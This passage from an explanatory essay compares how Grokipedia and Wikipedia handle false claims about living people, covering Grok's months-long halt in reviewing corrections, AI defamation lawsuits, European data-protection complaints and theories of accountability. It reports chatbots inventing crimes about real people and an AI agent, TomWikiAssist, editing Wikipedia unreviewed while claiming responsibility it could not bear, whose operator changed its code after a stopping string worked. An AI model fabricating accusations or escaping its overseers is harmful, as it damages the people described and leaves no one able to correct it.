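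Grok made no decisions on those pages in the three months before the study. On the page about ChatGPT, it approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day people submitted them, and decided none of the later ones. The pattern was the same for leading politicians of both parties and for a second-division football club, so the halt was not limited to particular subjects. Spam does not explain it either, since 97% of all the suggestions were factual corrections. The shutdown seems to have begun inside the company, because Grok's own accounts had, in stages, stopped proposing changes between March and mid-April.

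In early August, 13,002 suggestions in the sample were still unresolved. Readers had submitted an average of 216 a week since April, or only about 3,000 in total, so most of the backlog probably dated from before the halt or from its first days. The sample covered a small part of the site and was weighted towards popular pages, so the full number of unresolved suggestions was presumably higher.

DiResta and Robertson also found a likely reason the log showed accepted suggestions as rejected. The mass rewrite in March had apparently replaced the passages that readers had highlighted, so the system could no longer find them and attached the message "Highlighted section not found". Someone whose correction had survived in the article would still see it listed as rejected, and if the error came back, she would have no reliable public record that Grok had accepted the correction.

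xAI did not announce the halt, and the form went on accepting suggestions. The public feed of recent edits had already broken between mid-January and early March, so readers couldn't easily tell whether a fault was hiding Grok's decisions or Grok had stopped making them. One frequent contributor wrote in June that somebody he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end.

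The journalist Alexios Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, that he had emailed xAI about the halt and received no answer. DiResta told Klonick that she hadn't contacted the company because it had answered her last three emails with poop emojis. She found a Grok reply to a user on X with the claim that edits had stopped in April, but she suspected that it repeated her own article.

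For more than five months, Grokipedia failed the first of the four tests, which made the others irrelevant. Reeve could have typed her correction into the form and watched its label for weeks without learning that no person or model would read it. Wikipedia can also leave a complaint unanswered, but she could have tried another route there.

### The restart

Descriptions of Grokipedia as frozen are out of date, because Grok began deciding suggestions again in late September 2026. Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, published on the Russian business site RB.ru on 30 September, reported that Grok had already checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. Version 0.3 of Grokipedia appeared around the same time. Its homepage lists the latest edits, and a redesigned live page shows more recent changes at once than the old one, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本*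 (2026).

The procedure is essentially unchanged. Grok judges readers' suggestions, and the site shows the outcome. In November Adair still found it less transparent than Wikipedia. Nobody has published a new measurement of how long Grok takes to decide, or established whether it has processed the 13,002 old suggestions.

Many articles were still out of date when the decisions resumed. For Silverman's *Briefing* (2026), Mantzarlis checked the Grokipedia pages of ten countries whose leadership had changed since April and found that eight listed the wrong head of government. The page on the United Kingdom still had Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Wikipedia's editors had made the change the same day. The SpaceX page now mentioned the share sale in its third paragraph, but later sections still described it as a future event, which suggests that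 Grok had corrected one passage without checking the rest.

A restart helps less prominent people only if somebody submits a correction or Grok checks their page again. If Grok hadn't yet detected that Britain had a new prime minister, it was unlikely to have detected that Reeve was never married. Outdated information can also be damaging. If prosecutors dropped a charge in May, a biography last revised in April would still describe the person as awaiting trial.

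### Speed and durability

The median of three minutes covers only the suggestions that Grok decided. Grokipedia had been online for about 337 days when decisions resumed, and on about 158 of them (47%) Grok had decided nothing. If Reeve had found the false divorce on a random one of those 337 days and complained at once, she would have had a slightly better than even chance of a quick answer. Otherwise she would have waited 79 days on average, even if Grok had cleared the whole queue on the day it restarted. Her average wait across both cases would have been about 37 days.

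No comparable figure exists for Wikipedia. A volunteer could answer Reeve within the hour or not at all, so Yassin's dislike of depending on strangers is understandable. The volunteers' great advantage is that they don't all stop at once. If the first editor ignores her, thousands of others can still act, and a noticeboard stays open when some of its regulars leave. But a single company decides whether Grok reviews anything. The company could greatly reduce the risk of relying on it by announcing any halt, closing the form while it lasts and giving people who report serious errors about themselves an email address that a person reads.

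Corrections also have to last through later rewrites. A model that drafts an article afresh from its sources may bring back a claim it deleted months earlier, because whatever caused the mistake is still there. A Wikipedia editor who rewrites a biography can find the earlier argument on the talk page. xAI could give Grok something similar by keeping each accepted correction, with its reasons, and checking every new draft against the list. The list would need to record the substance of the correction, for instance that Reeve has never been married, because a record tied to a highlighted sentence is useless once that sentence is gone.

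People currently have to keep checking whether a correction has lasted. DiResta and Robertson found that more than half of Grokipedia's contributors had suggested only one edit. Many of them presumably never returned after fixing an error, so they would not notice if it reappeared. On Wikipedia, anyone with an account can add an article to a watchlist, which shows recent changes to it, and other editors may be watching it too. A machine-written encyclopedia could automatically notify people whenever a passage they had corrected changed again.

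## Who is legally responsible for a false biography

If Wikipedia's volunteers or Grok doesn't correct a false biography, its subject can go to court or, in Europe, to a data-protection regulator. American law usually protects the organisation that hosts Wikipedia from claims over what volunteers write, but it probably doesn't protect a company whose own model wrote the text.

### What a defamation claim requires

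Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages somebody's reputation, and libel is its written form. Suppose an online encyclopedia falsely reports that Anna Reeve, the invented charity director, has a conviction for fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's guide, lists what she would have to prove in an American court:

1. Someone published the statement, which can mean showing it to just one other person.
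2. It was a false statement of fact about her, and not merely an opinion.
3. The publisher was at fault.
4. It harmed her reputation.

Fault is usually the hardest to prove. A private person normally has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The US Supreme Court set this standard in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, so that an honest mistake would not ruin people who criticised officials. Some people are public figures on only one subject. A court might treat Reeve as a public figure in a dispute over her charity's campaigns but not in one over her marriage.

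Defamation law, like Wikipedia's policy on living people, protects private people more than public figures. But the law puts the burden of proof on Reeve, while Wikipedia's editors put it on whoever wants to keep the claim.

### Why the Wikimedia Foundation is hard to sue

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*). An information content provider is anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. For a Wikipedia article, that normally means the volunteers who wrote it.

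Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an online service. A New York court had held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards, which gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that risk. It also protects a service that reads a complaint and does nothing. Law professor Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) stresses that the law covers a decision to leave text up as much as a decision to remove it. So in the United States, the Foundation could refuse Reeve's request without being liable, even if she proved that the fraud claim was false. A New Jersey court dismissed a literary agent's claims against the Foundation on this ground in 2008.

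Section 230 doesn't cover text that the Foundation's own staff write, and it doesn't bind foreign courts, so judges in Portugal and India could order removals. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California, where the Foundation is based, ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the law's main benefit had been ending bad cases as early as possible. If he is right, the Foundation will still win such cases, but later and at greater cost.

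### Suing the editor

Section 230 does not protect the editor who wrote the false sentence, so Reeve could sue that person. In 2007 the golfer Fuzzy Zoeller sued a Miami company after somebody used its network to add false claims to his Wikipedia article.

She would first have to identify the editor, as Seigenthaler would have had to do. American courts don't unmask anonymous writers on request. In *Doe v. Cahill*, a 2005 case about comments on a local politician, Delaware's Supreme Court required a claimant to produce real evidence of defamation before the writer could be unmasked. The Foundation normally deletes the technical records that could identify an editor within 90 days. The hoax about Seigenthaler stayed up for longer than that, so even if a court granted someone in his position access today, the records might already be gone.

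Careful editors face less legal risk than hoaxers. An editor who accurately summarises a report in a good newspaper is probably not negligent, even if the newspaper was wrong. The living-persons policy therefore protects the editors who follow it as well as the people they write about.

### Whether a model's owner has the same protection

Section 230 depends on who created the words, and on a site like Grokipedia that can differ from one sentence to the next.

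If Grok copied a false sentence from Wikipedia, xAI could argue that the information came from another provider. This argument could matter because much of the site's text at launch was copied. If Grok invented the claim, or merged two people with the same name, nobody else provided it. A paraphrase falls between these cases. The federal appeals court that covers California held in 2008, in a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A site might keep its protection if it faithfully summarized somebody's false accusation, but should lose it if its summary changed "investigated" to "convicted".

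The lawsuits so far mostly concern statements that AI made up. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* describes the case of a Utah man who says that accusations against him appeared only in Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results. According to the post, this is usual in such cases. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post, discussed why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

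Quinn Emanuel's lawyers call the question unsettled. In a later review, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the firm reported that courts were deciding many early cases about generative AI under ordinary law, without discussing Section 230. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that judges seem more reluctant to apply the statute at the start of a case. Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss the best-known of these lawsuits. It probably would have if it had expected the statute to protect its model's words, although it could still raise it later.

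### The American cases

| Case | Court | False claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia state court | A radio host embezzled money | OpenAI won on 19 May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware state court | An activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it on 24 July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Federal court in Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence | Allowed in part in September 2026; complaint amended on 14 October |
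| LTL LED v. Google | Minnesota state court | Minnesota sued a solar company for deceptive practices | Returned from federal court in January 2026 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | Federal court in Maryland | An aerospace educator was a convicted terrorist | Sent to private arbitration in October 2024 |

Mark Walters's case was the first to reach a decision, but it was a weak case. A journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The answer included a claim that Walters had embezzled from the group. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and within about 90 minutes he had established that this claim was invented.

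Judge Cason gave three separate reasons for ruling against Walters. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Second, OpenAI had been neither negligent nor malicious, and Walters had not challenged its expert's evidence about how hard the company worked to reduce errors. Third, Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. He could not get punitive damages either, according to ABA Journal, because he had never asked for a correction.

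Cason also rejected the argument that a company is negligent simply for releasing a model it knows will make mistakes. That rule would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was. But her reliance on OpenAI's warnings to users is harder to apply to other cases. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if a disclaimer is enough, nobody can win a case of this kind.

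Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI products generated about him between August and October 2025. Google argued that he had not shown who read them, had not shown actual malice, and had not described any harm recognised under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. It did not argue that any of the statements were true. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments, but she was deciding only whether he could possibly win, and Delaware sets a particularly low bar at this stage.

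Some of his evidence is poor. He relied on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly call its AI a habitual liar and then believe this statement. Adams answered that the figure might be right. But chatbots don't normally have access to such figures, so it may well be invented too, and the plaintiff will need better evidence at trial.

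Starbuck's evidence of fault is stronger. To prove actual malice by a company, a claimant must show it in the particular people responsible for the publication. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached the right people, who then did nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, Google will struggle to claim an honest mistake. Adams postponed deciding what effect Google's disclaimers had, because nobody had shown which warnings users saw. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly hired him as a consultant under the settlement.

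James Keene served time for a drug offence, helped the FBI from inside prison and became the subject of a television series. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that, in May 2025, an AI Overview stated that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". His complaint says that Wikipedia's article contained no such claim. The model may have confused him with the prisoner he informed on, who is serving life. The credit to Wikipedia gave readers more reason to believe the claim, and Wikipedia's editors could not correct it because the error did not come from their article.

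Google argued that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to a Mealey's report of January 2026. Judge Thomas Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, and let part of the case continue. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported the ruling on 14 September. Durkin treated Keene as a public figure for this subject, so Keene must prove actual malice. The amended complaint says Google privately apologised for the error in 2025, and alleges further false statements between June and September 2026. If both allegations are true, Google kept publishing false claims about Keene after admitting the error to him.

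The Minnesota case may be the most dangerous for Google. The solar company, which trades as Wolf River Electric, says customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview reported a lawsuit by the state's attorney general that never happened. It is seeking between $110 million and $210 million in damages. Unlike Walters, the company can point to lost money and to readers who had no particular reason to doubt what they read. No court has ruled on these claims yet. *Large Libel Models*, Reason's collection of Volokh's posts, records that the federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline.

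### German courts and the platform's own words

In 2026 the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to a summary quoted by Techdirt, the model had confused the publishers with dubious companies and made connections that did not appear in any of the pages it linked to. The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, and Google had not responded adequately.

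The court treated the Overview as Google's own content. An ordinary search result points to what somebody else wrote, but the Overview contained "independent, new, and substantive statements", according to the ruling quoted in Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026). Only Google could adjust the system that produced them. The court also rejected the defence that users know they should check the answers. The order is preliminary, so a full hearing could still lead to a different result.

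The publishers' task was easier than Starbuck's partly because they asked for the false statements to be stopped. German law generally allows this without proof that whoever published the statement was at fault, which matters only for damages. This suits a person who mainly wants the falsehood removed. It also avoids the question of what a company knew when its model wrote a sentence that no employee had read.

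*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against xAI over a false statement that its chatbot, Grok, had posted on X about the funding of Campact, a campaigning group.

### What a case about Grokipedia would turn on

That dispute concerned a post on X. None of the American cases in Volokh's collection, which numbered nine by the time of the Starbuck ruling, is about a Grokipedia article. This is only moderate evidence that nobody has sued over one, because a small case in a local court can easily go unnoticed.

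Someone who sued xAI in the United States over an encyclopedia entry would have some advantages over Starbuck. A chatbot gives its answers privately and may word them differently each time, so Starbuck has to find the people who received them. An encyclopedia article is the same public page for everyone. Adams cited a federal ruling that courts presume publication when an article appears in a circulated periodical, and a claimant could ask for the same presumption. xAI would also struggle to argue that nobody takes the text as fact, because it labels entries "fact-checked by Grok".

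Fault would be harder to prove. Savage, the reporter whose entry contained invented criticism, could show from the public log that Grok had rejected a detailed correction. But if only Grok read that correction, nobody at xAI knew about the error, and American courts look for actual malice in people. A company could therefore reduce its risk by keeping its staff from seeing complaints, whereas Reeve needs staff to see them. She could avoid this problem by writing to xAI's legal department, as Starbuck did with Google's.

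Timing might also matter, because courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication, and an article online since October was published before its subject could complain. If Grok rewrote the page after the company received her letter and kept the false claim, she could argue that this was a new publication by a company that now knew the claim was false. No court seems to have decided how this applies to an encyclopedia that AI rewrites.

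Reeve is a private person and would normally need to show only negligence. She could point out that xAI's correction form kept accepting requests for five months while nothing was answering them. Cason excused OpenAI partly because of the effort it put into avoiding errors, and a judge seems unlikely to give xAI similar credit for an unattended form.

### Courts and communities

Wikipedia's editors are accountable mainly to each other, and American courts seldom hold the Wikimedia Foundation liable for what the editors write. xAI has no comparable community, but people can easily identify and sue it, it has the money to pay damages, and it probably can't claim that someone else wrote the text.

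Legal exposure may be a point in favour of the machine-written encyclopedia for someone with a strong case, but it also encourages a publisher to remove true statements. If a rich man threatens to sue over an accurate, well-sourced paragraph about his fraud conviction, the Foundation can leave it up at little risk. A company without that protection might find it cheaper to delete the paragraph. It could also block the man's name, as OpenAI apparently did with the names of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley.

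So far, xAI's greater legal exposure is mostly theoretical. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, and none of the ongoing lawsuits in the table has reached trial.

### People who can't afford a lawsuit

The plaintiffs who have got furthest in these cases are a radio host, an activist, an author with a television series and a company claiming at least $110 million. One objection is that the courts are no help to someone like Reeve.

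The costs support the objection. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. If a case costs Reeve $150,000 and she has one chance in three of winning, it is worth bringing only if she expects an award above $450,000. A false claim that she divorced would not bring her anything like that. English law requires her to show that the statement has seriously harmed her reputation or is likely to. Obscure people do sue, such as the Utah man and Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator whom Microsoft's Bing had merged with a convicted terrorist called Jeffrey Battle. But the court sent Battle's case to private arbitration, so it may never produce a ruling that helps anyone else.

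Other people's lawsuits could still help Reeve if they made companies more careful with everybody. Wolf River's case might do this, because a large award would make it look cheaper to check accusations before publishing them. Blocking the two names is a less encouraging precedent, since it changed nothing for people who had not complained.

European data-protection law gives people without money a better option. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and lets people demand that errors be corrected or erased. Anyone dissatisfied with the result can complain to a national regulator without paying a fee or proving malice or financial loss.

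Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered with an invented story that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years, mixed with correct details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf. It asked the regulator to order the false output deleted and the model changed, and to impose a fine. An American defamation claim would probably have failed, because he had no evidence that anybody else had seen the story.

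The regulation also covers errors too minor for a libel case. In 2024, noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had told the complainant that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. An encyclopedia would have a much weaker excuse because it can edit the page.

Data-protection law is a less certain remedy against an encyclopedia than against a chatbot. European countries must make exceptions for journalism and for academic and literary expression, and both Wikipedia and Grokipedia could claim those exceptions. Regulators can also take years to decide a complaint, and the page may stay unchanged in the meantime.

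## Accountable judgement, and whether machine writing must lose it

A court can award Anna Reeve, the invented charity director, damages for a false claim of fraud, but it will not normally decide whether a true report of her treatment for depression belongs in her biography. An editor or a model has to decide that. When an editor chooses badly, other editors can ask why and change the result. There is an argument that a machine-written encyclopedia can never offer this accountability, however good its model becomes.

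### What makes a judgement accountable

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In this sense, a minister is accountable to parliament and a Wikipedia editor to other editors. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies almost the same definition to AI and concludes that people too often cannot question today's systems, let alone sanction them.

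For an encyclopedia, the definition comes to four requirements:

1. People can trace a decision to whoever made it. A pseudonym is enough if the same person stays behind it.
2. The decider's reasons are on record, where others can examine them.
3. Somebody else can overrule the decision.
4. A decider who behaves badly can lose something, such as the right to decide.

Bovens's definition doesn't mention overruling, but an encyclopedia needs it, because punishing an editor does not take Reeve's illness out of her article.

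Accountability is different from accuracy. A model could get every fact about Reeve right even if nobody could question it, and an editor who gives reasons and accepts rulings can still be wrong. Transparency doesn't guarantee accountability either. LLMpedia publishes every prompt and verdict, but nobody there rules on complaints. Wikipedia's oversighters work in secret but must still justify themselves to each other. Legal liability is also separate from accountability. Google may owe damages for a sentence that no employee read, and Wikipedia's volunteers answer to each other even when no court can reach them.

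### How Wikipedia's editors hold each other to account

Wikipedia's revision histories, talk pages and reverts meet the first three requirements for most decisions, and the Arbitration Committee publishes each member's vote. Sanctions range from a warning to a permanent ban.

The *Proposed decision* in one case before Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee calls articles about living people "among the most sensitive content on Wikipedia". The committee has designated them a contentious topic, which gives administrators extra powers to sanction editors. Suppose an editor keeps inserting a tabloid story about Reeve after learning of the designation. According to Wikipedia's general sanctions page, any administrator not involved in the dispute can block the editor for up to a year, ban them from an article or a whole subject, or limit their reverts. An editor banned from biographies of living people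 could still write about railways. If these measures aren't enough, a group of administrators can agree on others.

Administrators can lose their powers too. Bri (2020) reported in *Two prominent administrators removed* that the committee removed two long-serving administrators, RHaworth and Kudpung, in February 2020. In the Kudpung case, one arbitrator spoke of dispelling a "blue wall of silence", a phrase for police officers who protect each other, which suggests that administrators had been slow to criticise a colleague.

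Ordinary editors no longer have to wait for the committee to act against an administrator. Under Wikipedia's administrator recall procedure, an administrator must win a new vote or lose the role if enough editors sign a petition within thirty days. A petition about the administrator Night Gyr reached the threshold in July 2025, after 20 days.

### Six years of revenge edits

These powers help only if somebody uses them. An account called Qworty made about 13,000 edits between 2007 and 2013. Salon's *Revenge, ego and the corruption of Wikipedia* (2013) identified the person behind it as the novelist Robert Clark Young, who first denied it, then admitted it.

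Young had attended a writers' conference in 2001 where, according to a staff member, his work was poorly received. Qworty later edited the articles about several writers connected with the conference, including Barry Hannah, who had helped teach Young's workshop. In one night in January 2013, Qworty made 14 edits to Hannah's article, removed a list of his prizes and changed the cause of his death from natural causes to "alcoholism". Hannah's obituaries had reported a heart attack after years of sobriety. Another editor later removed the claim about alcoholism.

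Hannah had been dead for nearly three years, too long for the living-persons policy to cover him, but it did cover other people Qworty had targeted. In April 2013 the novelist Amanda Filipacchi criticised Wikipedia in The New York Times for sexist editing, and Qworty made a series of hostile edits to pages associated with her. Qworty had also played a leading part in getting the article on the writer David Jay Brown deleted in November 2012, Salon (2013) reported.

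Almost everything needed to hold Qworty accountable was available. The edit history tied the edits to the account, and Jimmy Wales had rebuked Qworty at least three times. But no serious penalty followed until a reporter got involved. Qworty claimed to be rooting out conflicts of interest and self-promotion, and some editors defended the edits about Filipacchi on those grounds. They could read Qworty's reasons but could not see that Young, who ran the account, had old quarrels with some of the people whose articles he was cutting. Young maintained that all his edits had followed policy.

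Editors then blocked the account indefinitely for harassment, repeated lying and breaking the living-persons policy, according to Salon's *Wikipedia cleans up its mess* (2013). Wales wrote that he would have banned Qworty years earlier and that the failure to do so pointed to "serious deficiencies in our systems". The article also describes an awkward effect of Wikipedia's rule against outing, or revealing an editor's real identity. If Young had not confessed on the site, an editor could have been blocked for linking to Salon's story there.

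The researchers who exposed Young, critics of Wikipedia from the site Wikipediocracy, worked largely from Wikipedia's public edit histories. Grokipedia's readers have no such histories to search. However, Wikipedia's histories had been public for six years before anyone put the evidence together.

### Whether editors should have to give their names

Larry Sanger thinks the people with the most power on Wikipedia should give up their pseudonyms. In September 2025 he counted 62 accounts belonging to arbitrators, CheckUsers (who can see other users' internet addresses) or bureaucrats (who can appoint and remove administrators). Only nine, or 14.5%, appeared to use a full real name. In *Reveal who Wikipedia's leaders are*, Sanger argues that journalists who get things wrong damage their own reputations, whereas a pseudonymous arbitrator risks nothing outside Wikipedia. People who want to sue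 cannot find the editor, and readers cannot tell whether an arbitrator has a personal interest in the case.

He wants the Wikimedia Foundation to require real names from these editors, help those who face threats, and buy them liability insurance. The Foundation could arrange payment if too few people volunteered. He also proposes letting each person described publish an official response, linked prominently from the article.

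The main reply is that anonymity protects volunteers from the people they write about. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, a long-time editor argues that naming the volunteers would harm intellectual freedom. The editor cites a leaked plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to expose editors' identities, and a demand by Republicans in the US House of Representatives for information about editors who had written on Israel and Palestine. The risk extends beyond the United States. The Wikimedia Foundation received 20 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025, eight of them from India, according to The Signpost's *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*. The Foundation partly complied with one, from France, and fully complied with none.

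Naming the 62 would not have exposed Qworty, who held none of these positions. Editors who risked reprisals at home if named would probably leave hard cases about powerful people to others. But Sanger is right that the pseudonyms hide conflicts of interest, which matter more in an arbitrator than in someone who corrects punctuation.

As a compromise, administrators could identify themselves privately to the Foundation. Wikipedia's failed proposal on administrator accountability suggested this, and noted that oversighters and CheckUsers already had to do so. Private identification could deter the worst abuses by administrators, but it wouldn't tell Reeve whether an administrator worked for a rival charity. Sanger's response pages would help her more, without requiring any editor to give up a pseudonym.

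In June 2026 editors banned Sanger himself after he invited his 91,000 followers on X to influence a discussion on Wikipedia. Many editors also thought his statements amounted to calls for outing. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that the ban was imposed before the minimum of 72 hours had passed, lifted, and imposed again when the discussion closed. Sanger called the process a kangaroo court, with no formal charges and no separation of prosecutor and judge. His complaint has some merit, since an editor's accusers can also help form the consensus. But he could read every argument against him, and the early ban was corrected.

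### The argument that the loss is inevitable

Wikipedia's accountability is imperfect, but a machine-written encyclopedia might be unable to have any. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Protecting living people takes judgement about particular cases.
2. Whoever makes these judgements must be answerable for them.
3. To be answerable, a decider must be open to sanction.
4. A model is not open to sanction.
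5. So a machine-written encyclopedia cannot have accountable editorial judgement.

A machine-written encyclopedia could make far fewer judgements than Wikipedia's editors do, but it could not avoid them entirely. Filters and fixed rules could deal with home addresses and the names of suspects who are not public figures, but someone still has to decide whether a town councillor is a public figure. No rule that editors agreed on settled what to call Chelsea Manning's article in August 2013. Stricter rules would remove more of these decisions but would also exclude accurate and useful facts.

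The claim that judgements must be answerable is more open to dispute. Patients accept results from a blood-testing machine without an explanation, because laboratories know how often it is wrong. If a model made half as many factual errors about living people as Wikipedia's editors, Reeve might reasonably prefer it. But an error rate can be measured only where there is an agreed right answer, and there is none on whether her depression belongs in her biography. A model's choices there could only be compared with those of people whose judgement readers already trust, and those people would have to explain their choices. On such questions, Reeve can only ask for a reason and a chance to dispute it.

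Sanctions matter less to ordinary decisions than the argument implies. When an appeal court reverses a judge, she normally keeps her job and salary. Most editors who lose an argument on a talk page face no penalty either. Giving reasons and allowing decisions to be overruled is enough to deal with honest mistakes, and a machine-written encyclopedia could do both if people heard the appeals. Sanctions become necessary when somebody keeps making the same kind of bad decision, as Qworty did.

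*No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, argues that a model cannot be meaningfully sanctioned because it cannot understand or experience the consequences. It calls this "sanction incapacity" and maintains that better engineering will not remove it. One interviewee, an AI strategy adviser, doubted that it makes sense to punish a machine that nobody can rehabilitate.

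Whether this rules out accountable judgement depends on what a sanction is for. Wikipedia's blocking policy describes blocks as a way to prevent damage, not as punishment. xAI can prevent damage by withdrawing Grok or changing its training, and retraining might correct a model more reliably than the threat of a sanction corrects a person. But a retrained model cannot be blamed, and somebody has to decide to retrain it. If nobody outside xAI can make the company act, its power to correct Grok does not make Grok's judgements accountable to the people they affect.

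### An agent that took responsibility

Wikipedia's editors met this problem in March 2026, when an account called TomWikiAssist began to write articles, some of them on AI safety. Volunteers recognised the style and flagged the account, which turned out to be an AI agent, a program that acts by itself, built on Anthropic's Claude. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* quotes its user page, which said "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing". This meant nothing in practice, because the agent had nothing to lose if its claims were false.

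An administrator blocked the AI agent TomWikiAssist and later asked whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. According to *The Interrogation* (2026), a blog post in the agent's name, the operator set a general direction, the model picked the articles, and the operator did not review the edits before they went live. The post also describes the difficulty well, noting that talk pages and appeals assume someone who can be reasoned with and who persists from one session to the next.

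The block worked in the sense that it kept the account from editing articles. An editor had also posted a string of characters that made the agent stop responding, but the string failed when someone tried it again days later. The editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. Only a sanction that reached the operator could have affected what the agent did next. The operator, a technology executive, called the ban an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo.

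### Who can answer for a model

The argument fails at its last step, which depends on the model having to answer for its own judgements. A newspaper editor answers for articles she did not write and for reports she bought from a news agency. A person could answer in the same way for what a model writes about Reeve.

Philosophers have argued over a similar question since Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He held that when a machine learns for itself, nobody can predict what it will do, so no human can be held responsible. In its review of the debate, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap is permanent fatalists, and people who think existing institutions can cope with it deflationists. Others look for a position in between. The philosopher Goetze, for example, thinks people can bear vicarious responsibility for a machine they are closely connected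 to.

For encyclopedias, the deflationists have the better case. xAI cannot predict which sentences will be false, but it knows that some will be, as does anyone who employs a hundred reporters. xAI is also easy to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the hardest cases are ones where nobody can identify a human owner, such as an agent that keeps running without one. TomWikiAssist came closer to that situation than Grokipedia does.

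*The Accountability Horizon* goes further than the earlier literature by proving that, under certain formal conditions, accountability is impossible for groups of people and AI agents. The proof applies to an encyclopedia only if its owner sets it up to meet those conditions. The owner decides how much the model may do without a person's approval.

A better objection is that the responsible person could be responsible in name only. If xAI put one employee's name on six million articles, that employee could not have judged them and would only take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. So whoever answers for a biography must have enough time to consider it and the authority to change it.

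### Two encyclopedias with the same text

Suppose the same model writes two encyclopedias that are identical word for word. Each biography in the first has an editor who must give reasons for its contents, whom others can overrule, and who can lose the job, while nobody is accountable for the second.

Both entries on Reeve falsely say that she is divorced. Someone who cares only about accuracy should see no difference between them on the day they appear. But when she complains, one encyclopedia has a person who must reply, and the other may have only a form, which might go unanswered for months, as Grokipedia's did in 2026.

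The editor's value lies in what would happen if the model were wrong, and readers cannot see that in the text. A defender of the model could change the example so that both encyclopedias always correct the same errors at the same moment. But if the editor never changes a word that the model would have left alone, then either the model needs no correction or the editor is not really judging.

Reeve might still choose the encyclopedia without an editor if it were accurate enough. Suppose it has serious errors in 10 of every 1,000 biographies and corrects a tenth of them, while the one with an editor has serious errors in 20 and corrects nine tenths. The first is left with nine bad biographies and the second with two. If the first had started with only one, it would have been the better choice for most people, though not for a person whose error was never fixed.

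Some people also mind being written about by a system that nobody answers for, even after it has corrected the error. Seigenthaler seems to have been one of them, if Sanger remembers their conversation correctly.

### Wikipedia's bans on AI-written text

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete obviously machine-written, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A guideline barred using language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, the editors replaced it with a ban on using the models to generate or rewrite any article's content. Quartz reported the vote as 40 to 2, while Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported overwhelming support among more than 40 editors.

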